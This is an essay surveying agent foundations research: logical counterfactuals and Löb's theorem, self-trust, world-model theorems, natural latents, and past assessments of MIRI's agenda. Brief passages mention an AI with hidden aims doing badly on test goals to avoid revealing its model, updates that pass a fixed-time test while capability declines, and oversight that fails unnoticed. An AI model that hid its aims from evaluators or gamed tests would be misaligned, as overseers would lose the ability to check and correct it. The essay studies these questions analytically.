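An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program and the rules of its world, under which it keeps whichever note it takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

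It seems unlikely to find such a proof, but let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
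4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by examining its own program.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent never makes a logical error, and more thinking time only makes the result more certain. It takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because this program takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A more even-handed program would look for any proof about the payoff from taking each note and act on the first one it found, so its choice would depend on the order of the search. Checking short proofs first works in this simple world, but misleading proofs can also be short, and they don't necessarily get longer as the world becomes harder to predict.

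Experts can miss this kind of mistake. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Andrew Critch and colleagues, studies programs that read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Löb's theorem sometimes helps such programs cooperate. If two programs each cooperate when they can prove that the other will, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and the theorem then implies that both do. But the paper also describes DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect", and gives an example in which DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

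*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that DIMCID, which was meant to cooperate conditionally, defects against every opponent, provided it can search through long enough proofs. If DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, you defect" is true, because its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make DIMCID defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect.

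### What would make a logical counterfactual right

People can test many ordinary counterfactuals. To find out what would happen if a ramp were icy, someone can pour water on it in freezing weather or change one line in a simulation. No such test exists for a choice that an agent's program rules out. Logic doesn't help, because every statement follows from a false one. If an agent takes the $5, then "if I took the $10 I would get $10" and "if I took the $10 I would get $0" are both true of it.

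We also can't simply ask which counterfactuals lead to the best decisions. To know that a decision is the best one available, we have to know what would have happened if we had chosen the others, which is the question counterfactuals are supposed to answer.

Everyone agrees on the answer to the five-and-ten problem, but not on what an agent should do in a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Many decision theorists think the agent should defect, since its choice can't affect the copy. Others think it should cooperate, since the copy is certain to do the same. Soares and Fallenstein favour cooperation but point out that a programmer who could change one player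 after the copying should make it defect. The answer depends on what else would change if the agent chose differently, and there is no accepted rule for deciding that.

Three repairs each achieve something:

- **Conditional probability.** The agent asks what it expects, given that it takes each action. If it is certain to take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero and the formula requires dividing by zero. A little randomness fixes the arithmetic but can leave misleading associations. Suppose an agent takes the best action only when a cosmic ray hits its circuits. It will then associate that action with being damaged, and expect to have to pay for a reset.
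- **Causal intervention.** The agent cuts its action off from whatever causes it, sets it to "take the $10" and follows the effects. That gives $10, as it should. Against a copy, however, the method holds the other player's choice fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating seems worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so both players defect and get 1 point instead of 2. The method also requires someone to draw the agent's action as a single point in a diagram, although the action comes from a great many transistors.
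- **Logical intervention.** The agent imagines a different output for its program wherever that program runs, so the copy's choice changes too. But Soares and Fallenstein ask what counts as the same program. The other player might run the same procedure in another programming language, or make the same choice only 98% of the time.

The inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues don't use logical counterfactuals. Their approach is enough for an agent that can try things repeatedly, but an agent faces some decisions only once.

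### Too hard, or not yet defined?

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, someone raised two objections to working on problems like these, and a working mathematician shared the feeling. The first was that most questions in computability theory are intractable because programs are so varied, and researchers there make progress by choosing areas with enough structure. Agent foundations has relied on proofs about programs since the early work on tiling. The second was that logical counterfactuals don't exist, so even listing the properties they ought to have takes philosophical progress.

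The first part is right about programs in general. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated test of updates to an AI system can always reach a verdict, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any test that always reaches a verdict, there is an update that runs the test on itself, then works badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Keeping the test secret or adding randomness doesn't restore the guarantee.

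But an agent that wants a successor can accept only programs that come with a proof of improvement, so it doesn't have to judge every possible program. Moser and colleagues show that this rule never accepts a bad update if the proof system is sound, although it misses infinitely many good ones. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for safety. The Löbian obstacle remains, since the successor may rely on proofs of its own, but the rule does show that we can learn little about the programs someone would choose from an impossibility result about all programs.

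Another restriction is to run each candidate for a fixed time and count its successes. The test then reliably measures success within that time, which may not be what people want. In an example of the kind Moser and colleagues construct, an agent can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and useless at another. Its score rises by one each time, so every update passes the test, but after five updates it can solve only five tasks. Restricting the problem makes it tractable, but researchers still need to find restrictions that keep the part people care about.

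Demski's recent theorems treat an agent as a table of what it does in each situation, rather than as an arbitrary program. They are therefore open to the opposite criticism, that they leave out too much of how a real agent computes its choices.

The second part of the objection is accurate, but defining logical counterfactuals is the aim of the research. Logical uncertainty was once in a similar position. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it was unclear which properties probabilities over logical statements should have, or which were possible. Two years later, logical induction, the field's best result, answered much of that. Rejecting the topic in 2014 because it was ill-defined would therefore have been a mistake.

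The comparison is weak in one respect, though, because a bet on a distant digit of π pays out when someone computes the digit, while a bet on what would have happened if the agent had taken the $10 never pays out. Claims about the digit were true or false before researchers had a definition of logical uncertainty, but it isn't clear that claims about logical counterfactuals are true or false without a definition. So the reply answers the charge that the work is pointless, but doesn't show that it is tractable.

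### What more work on each would bring

A solution to self-trust would help wherever AI systems propose changes to themselves or build other agents. It would also supply the missing part of two earlier problems, since mild agents and neutral agents can both lose their safe properties by delegating. The next step is to prove that some class of learning agents reduces its error about its later choices, or to find an agent that can't. Moser and colleagues also leave open how fast an agent's real performance can fall when the agent adapts to people's re-testing schedule.

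Few people have worked on self-trust, though the work dates back to at least 2013. Most posts on LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page are old, and Demski's 2025 project had four mentees. People still make small contributions to the proof-based version, such as *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), which looks for a tweak that restores a program's trust in itself. The probabilistic version is newer and its assumptions are getting weaker, so another ten years of work probably wouldn't just repeat the last ten. We already know that no consistent agent can prove itself right about everything, and that it may not need to, but much remains unsolved. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of the research he supervises, still refers to "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

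Logical counterfactuals would be useful mainly to other theorists at first. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a system that evaluates them poorly could be highly capable and still make systematically bad decisions, even with good goals. This is a serious possibility for a system that reasons about its own code or about people who can predict it. But nobody has shown that a trained system is likely to fall into the five-and-ten trap, and engineers can avoid the textbook case with causal intervention.

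As with any undefined problem, the next step is to list cases that a definition has to get right. The list could start with the two banknotes, the agent hit by a cosmic ray, and a corrected DIMCID that cooperates with a program that always cooperates. The copied player would have to be left off, or listed twice with different answers. A proof that no rule handles all the agreed cases would be as valuable as a rule that does. Philosophers have studied counterfactuals for decades, and alignment researchers have tried several repairs. These mostly fail when someone has to decide what changes along with the agent's choice, and more repairs of the same kind would probably fail there too.

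The problem scores highest on how much solving it would teach us about agents. People often know which note they will take and can still think sensibly about taking the other. We don't have a formal account of how they do this.

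## When behaviour reveals an agent's model, goals and concepts

Treating an agent as a table of what it does in each situation is convenient for proofs, but the table doesn't describe the agent's internal structure. The agent structure problem is whether a system that reliably achieves goals in many different environments must contain a model of the world, something that works as a goal, and concepts that others can recognise. A positive answer would let people infer what is inside a system from what it can do.

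In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair approaches the question through optimisation, which he describes as steering a system's state into a smaller region of all the states it could be in. The delivery robot does this by moving parcels that could end up anywhere in the building to the right desks. A bottle cap also does this by keeping water in the bottle, but nobody would call it an agent. Altair keeps a list of cases, from bottle caps to biological evolution, that a good definition has to classify correctly. He wants to measure how much a system is optimising and towards what, and to tell from a single snapshot whether it will optimise later. He suspects that a process that succeeds in a wide range of worlds has to work out which world it is in and choose its actions accordingly, and he asks how to prove this.

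### The lookup table

The standard counterexample is a lookup table. Suppose the robot observes one of ten things at each step and a delivery takes 20 steps. A table could list every possible series of observations and the right move for each. A robot that followed this table would deliver parcels as well as one that planned its routes, without working anything out.

The standard fix is to limit the system's size. The table would need 10²⁰ rows for the last step alone, or a hundred million terabytes at one byte per row, while a map of the building and a route planner fit on an ordinary memory card. A small system that still succeeds can't be storing every answer, so it must compute its answers from something shorter.

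But that something needn't be a map. A person who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect, without learning its layout. So a theorem would have to specify how varied the environments are, how small the system is, and what counts as a model.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about the first part of the question. It grew out of earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a model of what causes what. The newer theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. It makes three main assumptions:

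- The environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It always sees the current state and has at least two actions.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, and it responds without any randomness. A goal is a series of steps, such as "reach the lift, then be on the third floor", or a choice between several such series. The number of steps is the goal's depth.
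- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Now suppose the lift works 80% of the time and we want to find this out from the robot's choices alone. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then have the lift work at most *k* times in ten tries, or turn right and then have it work more than *k* times in ten. The first turn commits the robot to one option, so a perfect robot chooses the more likely one. The chance of at most *k* successes is 32% at *k* = 7 and 62% at *k* = 8, so the robot turns right at 7 and left at 8. The switch at eight out of ten gives an estimate of 80%.

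The estimate is exact here by luck, since the robot would also switch at eight if the lift worked 76% of the time. More attempts narrow the range. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal of ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt takes two steps and the opening turn takes one. With δ = 0.1, the error in the lift's estimated reliability is at most 13 percentage points for ten attempts and 1.3 points for a thousand. Even a robot with only a tenth of the best possible success rate would reveal the lift's reliability to within 4 points over a thousand attempts.

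The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the lift drops a parcel once in a thousand rides, the bound for ten attempts allows an error of about one in a hundred, ten times the true probability. A competent agent may therefore know almost nothing about an unlikely accident.

The result also fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent can know which action is best for reaching each set of states without knowing how likely any action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent always chooses the best action, an observer can't use its choices to put bounds on these probabilities.

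### The test, and an extension

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and the extraction program saw only the agents' choices. The goal above compared a run of successes with a run of failures, but the test used simpler goals. For example, a perfect robot would aim for seven successes in a row with the lift (21%) rather than one failure (20%), but it would choose the failure over eight successes (17%). These two choices alone show that the lift works between about 79.7% and 81.2% of the time.

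With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The error fell even though every agent did as badly as possible on some goals, which violates the theorem's third assumption.

The experiment shows that the extraction works on imperfect agents. But every agent tested had an explicit model from the start and used it to plan, so the experiment can't show that agents trained without a model form one anyway, which is the more surprising claim.

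Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to log *n*/*n*, which is faster than the original bound. He also extends the original method to agents that do randomise, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two options already has at least half the best success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing.

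His extension to agents that can't see the whole environment is stranger, because it covers a robot to which every room looks the same. Cifuentes himself finds this counterintuitive. The goals refer to the real rooms, and there is no penalty for being slow, so the robot needs its knowledge only to choose its first turn. After that it can wander at random until it has tried the lift often enough, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. The theorem might be false if the goals referred only to what the robot could observe, because the robot might then not need to know the probabilities at all. It might also be false if there were a penalty for slowness.

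### What "contains" means, and where the goal comes from

The theorem also applies to the lookup table, so if its rows give good enough moves for enough goals, we can recover the lift's reliability from them. An agent "contains" a model in the sense that its behaviour determines one, whether or not any part of it stores the model or uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss their result's limitations. Their result is still much stronger than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. The "model" in that theorem can be a rule that takes the same action in every state.

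It is also easy to read too much into the new result, which shows that general-purpose agents need world models in this thin sense, but not that they need a separate simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments agents work in, cites the result as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. The term "world model" is confusing because people use it for everything from predictive models to video generators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds.

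The theorem also doesn't show that an agent has a goal. The experimenter supplies the goal every time, and the proof assumes that the agent pursues it competently. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a model, and Richens and colleagues infer the model from behaviour and a goal. If we know neither the robot's model nor its goal, we can't tell whether it takes the ramp because it believes the lift is unreliable or because it doesn't care when the parcel arrives.

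This gap matters most for the systems that worry people. An AI with hidden aims could model its surroundings very well but do badly on our test goals, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing. But if a cooperative agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same questions reveal that model, including its mistakes. For example, they might show that the robot thinks the lift works 95% of the time.

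### Finding the desk in someone else's model

All these questions rely on the experimenter's own list of states, with terms like "the lift" and "the third floor", but a trained system may not divide the world that way. MIRI's 2014 agenda already included the problem of taking a goal defined in one set of concepts and finding what it refers to in a model that uses different ones, which is known as ontology identification. Suppose the robot's goal is to put parcels on desks, and an engineer replaces its map with a network that predicts camera images. The new model may be far more accurate without any part labelled "desk". To keep the old goal, someone has to identify which patterns in the network correspond to desks.

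Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such a translation is certain to exist. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

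1. **Mediation.** Once we know the variable, *X*₁ tells us nothing further about *X*₂.
2. **Redundancy.** *X*₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is *X*₂ alone.

Their example with numbers is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Several variables might summarise what the two batches have in common:

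| Variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Roughly: each batch gives it to within about 3 percentage points |
| Which side came up more often in the first batch | No | Nearly: the second batch almost always has the same majority |
| The full list of flips in the first batch | Yes | No: the second batch can't supply it |

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. This is because everything the two batches share has to pass through the mediating variable, and the redundant variable consists entirely of things they share. The coin's bias should therefore determine the majority side, and it nearly does. After seeing the second batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. Almost all of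 this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most twice Carol's uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits.

The result about translation follows. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, and Bob's variable accounts for everything that connects *X*₁ and *X*₂, then Bob's variable determines Alice's, however strange his concepts are. For example, he might remember every flip in the first batch. No weaker conditions on Alice's variable would guarantee this, because Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, and hers must be recoverable from each alone. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other. These results hold approximately when the conditions do.

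Temperature is a more familiar example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable portion has almost the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about one portion from the details of a distant one. The desk's position is probably another example, since photographs from opposite sides of the room each show it, and it explains much of what they have in common.

The guarantee has gaps. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, and the coin has only an approximate one. If we round the bias to the nearest ten points, each batch will usually give the same answer, but the rounded figure leaves part of the connection between the batches unexplained. Finer rounding explains more, but the batches agree less often. We can also know that Bob's variable determines Alice's without knowing how to compute one from the other. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the agents to match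 words to variables.

Wentworth's broader natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts summarise the information about some part of the world that matters far away from it, and that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts. The theorem explains why this might hold for temperature or desks. It gives much less reason to expect it for "a delivery the recipient would be happy with", and people's goals involve many concepts like that.

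### Concepts as a way of filing information

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation starts from what people use concepts for. Shannon's information theory describes how to store information as compactly as possible when someone will need all of it. Eisenstat instead assumes that someone will ask particular questions, each of which can be answered with only part of what is stored. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski explains that compression mixes all the information together, while condensation also saves space but sorts the information into separate parts, so that answering a typical question requires only a few of them.

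A sensible filing system for Carol's coin would have one note for the bias and a separate note for each batch's remaining details. To answer a question about the second batch, she would read the bias note and that batch's note. The bias gets its own note because it is relevant to both batches, so it becomes a concept without anyone having to name it in advance.

In *Condensation*, his review of the theory, Demski compares its goals and methods to those of natural latents. Condensation's main attraction is that it compares ways of filing information, so it can still prefer one when nothing meets Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions. The drawback is that the result depends on which questions the information is used to answer. A courier and a cleaner who ask different things about the same office might file it differently, which would make translation between their concepts less certain. *A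 summary of condensation* describes the underlying worry that people can often divide up a model in many ways, depending on their assumptions and on implementation details.

The theory also needs work before it applies to actual computer files. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the digits are ones. The natural filing system has one note for the 70% figure and one for each digit. But a note can't be shorter than one bit, so a thousand digits need a thousand bits, whereas ordinary compression needs only about 881. The method would either drop the 70% figure or lump digits together. A possible repair is to let the shared note set probabilities for the others, so that a likely digit takes less than a bit.

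### Do the theorems apply to real networks?

Critics often say that results like these assume too much. No office has a fixed list of states, no trained system is competent at every goal up to some depth, and two networks never make exactly the same predictions. Elegant mathematics is no evidence that the assumptions are close enough to the truth, because far more models are elegant than useful. Scale is also a problem, since the 20-state environment has 2,000 transition probabilities and one with 1,000 states and 10 actions would have ten million.

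The complaint is fair, but these theorems are easier to test than most work in agent foundations, because people can build the agents. Programs that follow goals of the required kind already exist. Researchers could train networks without a built-in model to follow instructions in a simulated office where the researchers know every probability, then extract a model from the networks' choices. If the networks succeeded at long tasks but the extracted model was poor, the theorem would have little bearing on real training.

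Looking inside the same networks would test the stronger claim that they use a model. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, train a second program to read facts from a network's internal state, such as the position of the pieces in a game. They then change that state and check whether the network's moves change to match. Richens and colleagues point out that it can be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the network or in the second program. Their own method avoids this ambiguity and needs no access to the network's internals, but it can't show whether the network uses the model, so it makes sense to combine the two methods.

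To test for natural latents, someone could train two differently built networks on the same footage and check whether a variable that meets the two conditions, such as a desk's position, can be recovered from both. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that modern networks converge on similar internal representations. This is encouraging, but many of those networks learned from similar data with similar methods, so the convergence may be due more to how people train networks than to the world.

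### Who would use the answers, and what to do next

People who evaluate AI systems would use a solution to tell whether a system plans, and towards what. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, describes the more ambitious use of finding the component of an AI that works like a utility function and replacing it with the user's values. Any safeguard that mentions things in the world also needs ontology identification, which means finding what corresponds to those things in the system's model. An order to use one bucket doesn't help if nothing in the model corresponds to a bucket. Interpretability researchers would probably find many of the concepts without a theory, but a theory could indicate which ones to expect in the next system.

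There are good next steps in both theory and experiment. Cifuentes asks a well-defined question about which parts of an environment we can recover when goals refer only to what the agent observes. A harder problem is to add a size limit to the theorem and prove that small, competent systems must do something a lookup table doesn't. The experiment on agents trained without a model is probably the most urgent, because a clear failure would save theorists years of work.

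Shallow Review estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on natural abstractions. The theorems about world models are recent, and later work removed a major assumption within about a year, so the approach isn't exhausted.

We would learn a great deal about agents from a full solution. There are now theorems about when behaviour determines a model and when two minds must share a concept, but there is no comparable theorem about when a system has a goal of its own, which is the question people worried about AI care about most.

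## How past rankings fared, and what AI theorem-proving changes

The theorems about world models and shared concepts are too new for anyone to know what will come of them. But people judged the older problems ten years ago, so we can compare their expectations with what happened. The most thorough assessment came in 2016, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had to decide how much money to give MIRI.

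MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months, four of which had been written up. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, divided those four among themselves to review. Eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, did the same. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and how it might make AI safer.

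### The reviews of 2016

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the verdicts on three of the papers.

Reviewers thought most highly of a paper on self-trust by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They used proof-checking software to build a series of systems in which a program that can approve *n* generations of updates has successors that can approve *n* − 1. The outside reviewer called this "an important milestone" and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But nobody had yet used the software on a self-updating program. Both advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that practical AI systems would run into the self-trust problem. One expected such systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped.

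The second paper, "Inductive Coherence", was about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One outside reviewer thought the theorems were correct but saw no reason to care about the particular properties they established. The algorithm was also extremely slow, and anyone who had to stop it early couldn't tell how close its answer was to the final one. An adviser added that the definition measured a system's strength more than its safety. A system can miss patterns and still be safe if its uncertainty is well calibrated, while one that meets the definition can be confidently wrong until it has run long enough.

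The third paper was about making predictions when the right answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One reviewer found serious mistakes in the proof of the main result but suspected that considerable effort could fix them. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Most of them didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave the smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its assessment and partly because few other funders would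 support such work.

### What the reviewers missed

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither of the two papers on probability was compelling alone, but he was interested in how they fitted together. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relationships, so the probabilities of two mutually exclusive statements add up to at most 1. The method in the paper on delays learns from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The simplest ways to do these two things conflict, and the effort to reconcile them led to logical induction.

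Logical induction was the fifth result MIRI sent to Open Philanthropy, which did not show it to outside reviewers because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. After MIRI published it, a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding reviewed it very positively (MIRI, *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, 2017). Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It then recommended a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017).

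So the reviewers had a fair case against the two papers, but the papers were steps towards the field's best result. Reviewers who judge one paper at a time can easily miss such a connection in a young field. The sample was also unusual, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, and according to a MIRI employee it left out the one paper that MIRI had written for an academic audience, on the grain of truth problem.

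MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their reaction was weak evidence about progress, and outsiders had no good way to check MIRI's higher opinion of its own work. Soares hoped the work would become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

### Dewey's one chance in ten

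The excitement about logical induction was mostly about progress, which is a separate question from importance. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) is mainly about importance. Highly reliable agent design was MIRI's name for the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. It included decision theory, logical uncertainty, self-trust, and learning about a world that contains the learner.

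Dewey put the chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%, if they did little other alignment research. Allowing for other research lowered his estimate to about 10%. He had three main reasons:

- He couldn't find a single case in which a complete description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI had been available for years and hadn't done so.
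- Few AI researchers supported the work, including those who took the risks seriously.
- Another approach looked better to him, which was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system wouldn't need a perfect understanding of people, because even a vague one is enough to know that they don't want it to kill them.

He knew his second reason was shaky. He believed MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't think the same causes explained the AI researchers' lack of interest, because the reviewers had mostly understood the papers. He still wanted MIRI to continue at its existing size, since few others would do the work and he thought a 10% chance of it being useful was worth pursuing.

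Soares replied that people should not expect each problem to correspond to a particular disaster. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it. He compared early design mistakes to a 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text. That decision was still causing security flaws decades later.

Another commenter thought the rival approach, largely Christiano's, might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it, and pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Someone replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach before changing his mind. Christiano said that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, and that many of their difficulties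 would eventually turn up in MIRI's agenda too. He suggested working on those shared difficulties first, which is a good rule for ranking problems when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

Much of what Dewey expected has happened. Companies build their leading systems with deep learning rather than from a formal theory of reasoning. Most of them try to keep their language models safe by fine-tuning them to follow human preferences, according to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute.

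Soares had traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two questions. One was whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI arrives first, which it hasn't done so far. The other was how hard it is to align a system smarter than people without a principled understanding of how it reasons. This second question remains open because training on human judgement is easiest where people can judge the result. AISI warns that if oversight fails unnoticed in work that people can't evaluate directly, a powerful model could cause harm without obvious warning signs.

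### What became of the 2014 agenda

Dewey also recorded which of MIRI's topics interested other AI researchers in 2017. The next table lists their interest alongside the results from earlier sections.

| Topic | Outside interest in 2017 | What has happened since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Low | Logical induction answers much of it, but only in the limit |
| Self-improving agents | Low | Several partial ways around the Löbian obstacle |
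| Decision theory | Low | No agreed account of logical counterfactuals |
| Realistic world-models | Low | Reflective oracles let agents reason about their equals, but translating goals between models is only partly solved |
| Corrigibility | Higher | No accepted design meets all four of the original conditions |
| Value learning | Higher | Companies train on human feedback, without guarantees |

Logical induction, the clearest success, came from a topic that outsiders cared little about, while corrigibility attracted more interest and remains unsolved. In this small sample, outside interest was a poor guide to which problems could be solved. It has so far been a better guide to importance, since engineers have had little practical use for logical induction but already need systems that accept correction.

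Soares attributed MIRI's best results to "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning that some deep questions aren't especially hard but don't suit the standard methods of computer science. His examples included logical induction, the grain of truth problem, and the question of whether two different programs can safely cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

MIRI changed course in stages. It turned to full-time technical research in 2013, and in May 2016 it announced a second agenda, on machine learning, to run alongside the first. It had not yet published logical induction, so that result's success can't explain the decision. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one participant recalls that MIRI later "mostly gave up" on solving its technical agenda in time. Another reads *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and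 Soares, as arguing that people should halt the development of superhuman AI and work on increasing human intelligence.

If the first participant is right, MIRI ran short of time. Anyone who expects advanced AI within a few years has the same reason to avoid problems that take a long time to solve. Someone who expects it later has much less reason to avoid them, because a missed deadline doesn't show that a problem is unimportant or unsolvable.

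### Forty researcher-years

Wentworth has argued that MIRI's failures are weak evidence about what is tractable, because MIRI spent most of its history on narrower questions, especially self-reference, and seldom aimed directly at a general theory of agency. He expected people who did aim for one to make faster progress.

Scott Garrabrant, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, disagreed about how much Wentworth's aims differed from MIRI's. He thought Wentworth should give MIRI's lack of progress at least as much weight as if MIRI had pursued Wentworth's exact goal for half as long. But he said this wasn't a large adjustment, because MIRI had averaged only about four researchers working publicly on agent foundations over the previous decade.

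Four people working for ten years is 40 researcher-years. Suppose, in Cotton-Barratt's model, that difficulties range from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years and that there is initially a 50% chance that a solution exists. After 40 researcher-years without success, that chance falls to about 37%. If the team had split its time equally among the agenda's six topics, each would have received about seven researcher-years, and the chance that an unsolved topic has a solution would have fallen only to about 44%.

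Garrabrant's figure doesn't account for differences in ability, as he acknowledges, and it leaves out everyone outside MIRI. Even so, a small team's failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that the problem is impossible, and the reasons it failed are more informative.

The team's successes look better given how little effort went into them. If we count logical induction and the first work on reflective oracles as two major results, the team produced about one per 20 researcher-years. The next results may be harder, because people tend to solve the easier problems first.

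### What AI systems have proved so far

All these estimates assume that people do the proving. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

A large number of successes doesn't give us a success rate. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran a harder test in FrontierMath and reported that AI solved 2 of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős on a fixed budget. AI might have solved more with more money, but someone who needs an answer to a particular conjecture can't yet count on AI to provide it.

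Research that begins without a precise conjecture is even harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the questions were about machine learning, not agent foundations. The failures are still relevant because choosing what to investigate and judging what the results mean are large parts of work on undefined problems.

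The discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes a similar division of labour. The post mentions amateurs who ask an AI system for an important theorem and get it. A commenter replies that the big breakthroughs so far have come from strong professionals who ask for results they know to be important. The commenter finds the tools almost superhuman, but says there are too many possible approaches to search without some clever perspective. These are users' impressions, and the next model might have the missing perspective.

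### Are definitions still scarce?

AI theorem proving seems likely to make stated conjectures easy to prove, while good definitions stay scarce. If so, researchers should move away from problems that only need a proof and towards those that nobody has defined.

The 2016 papers are a useful test of what AI theorem-proving changes. With today's AI systems, MIRI could probably have found and fixed the mistakes in the paper on delays much sooner. The outside reviewer guessed that Fallenstein and Kumar's software had taken them less than a year, and they might have finished it faster with these systems. A machine-checked proof would have exposed the later mistake about DIMCID, the program that always defects.

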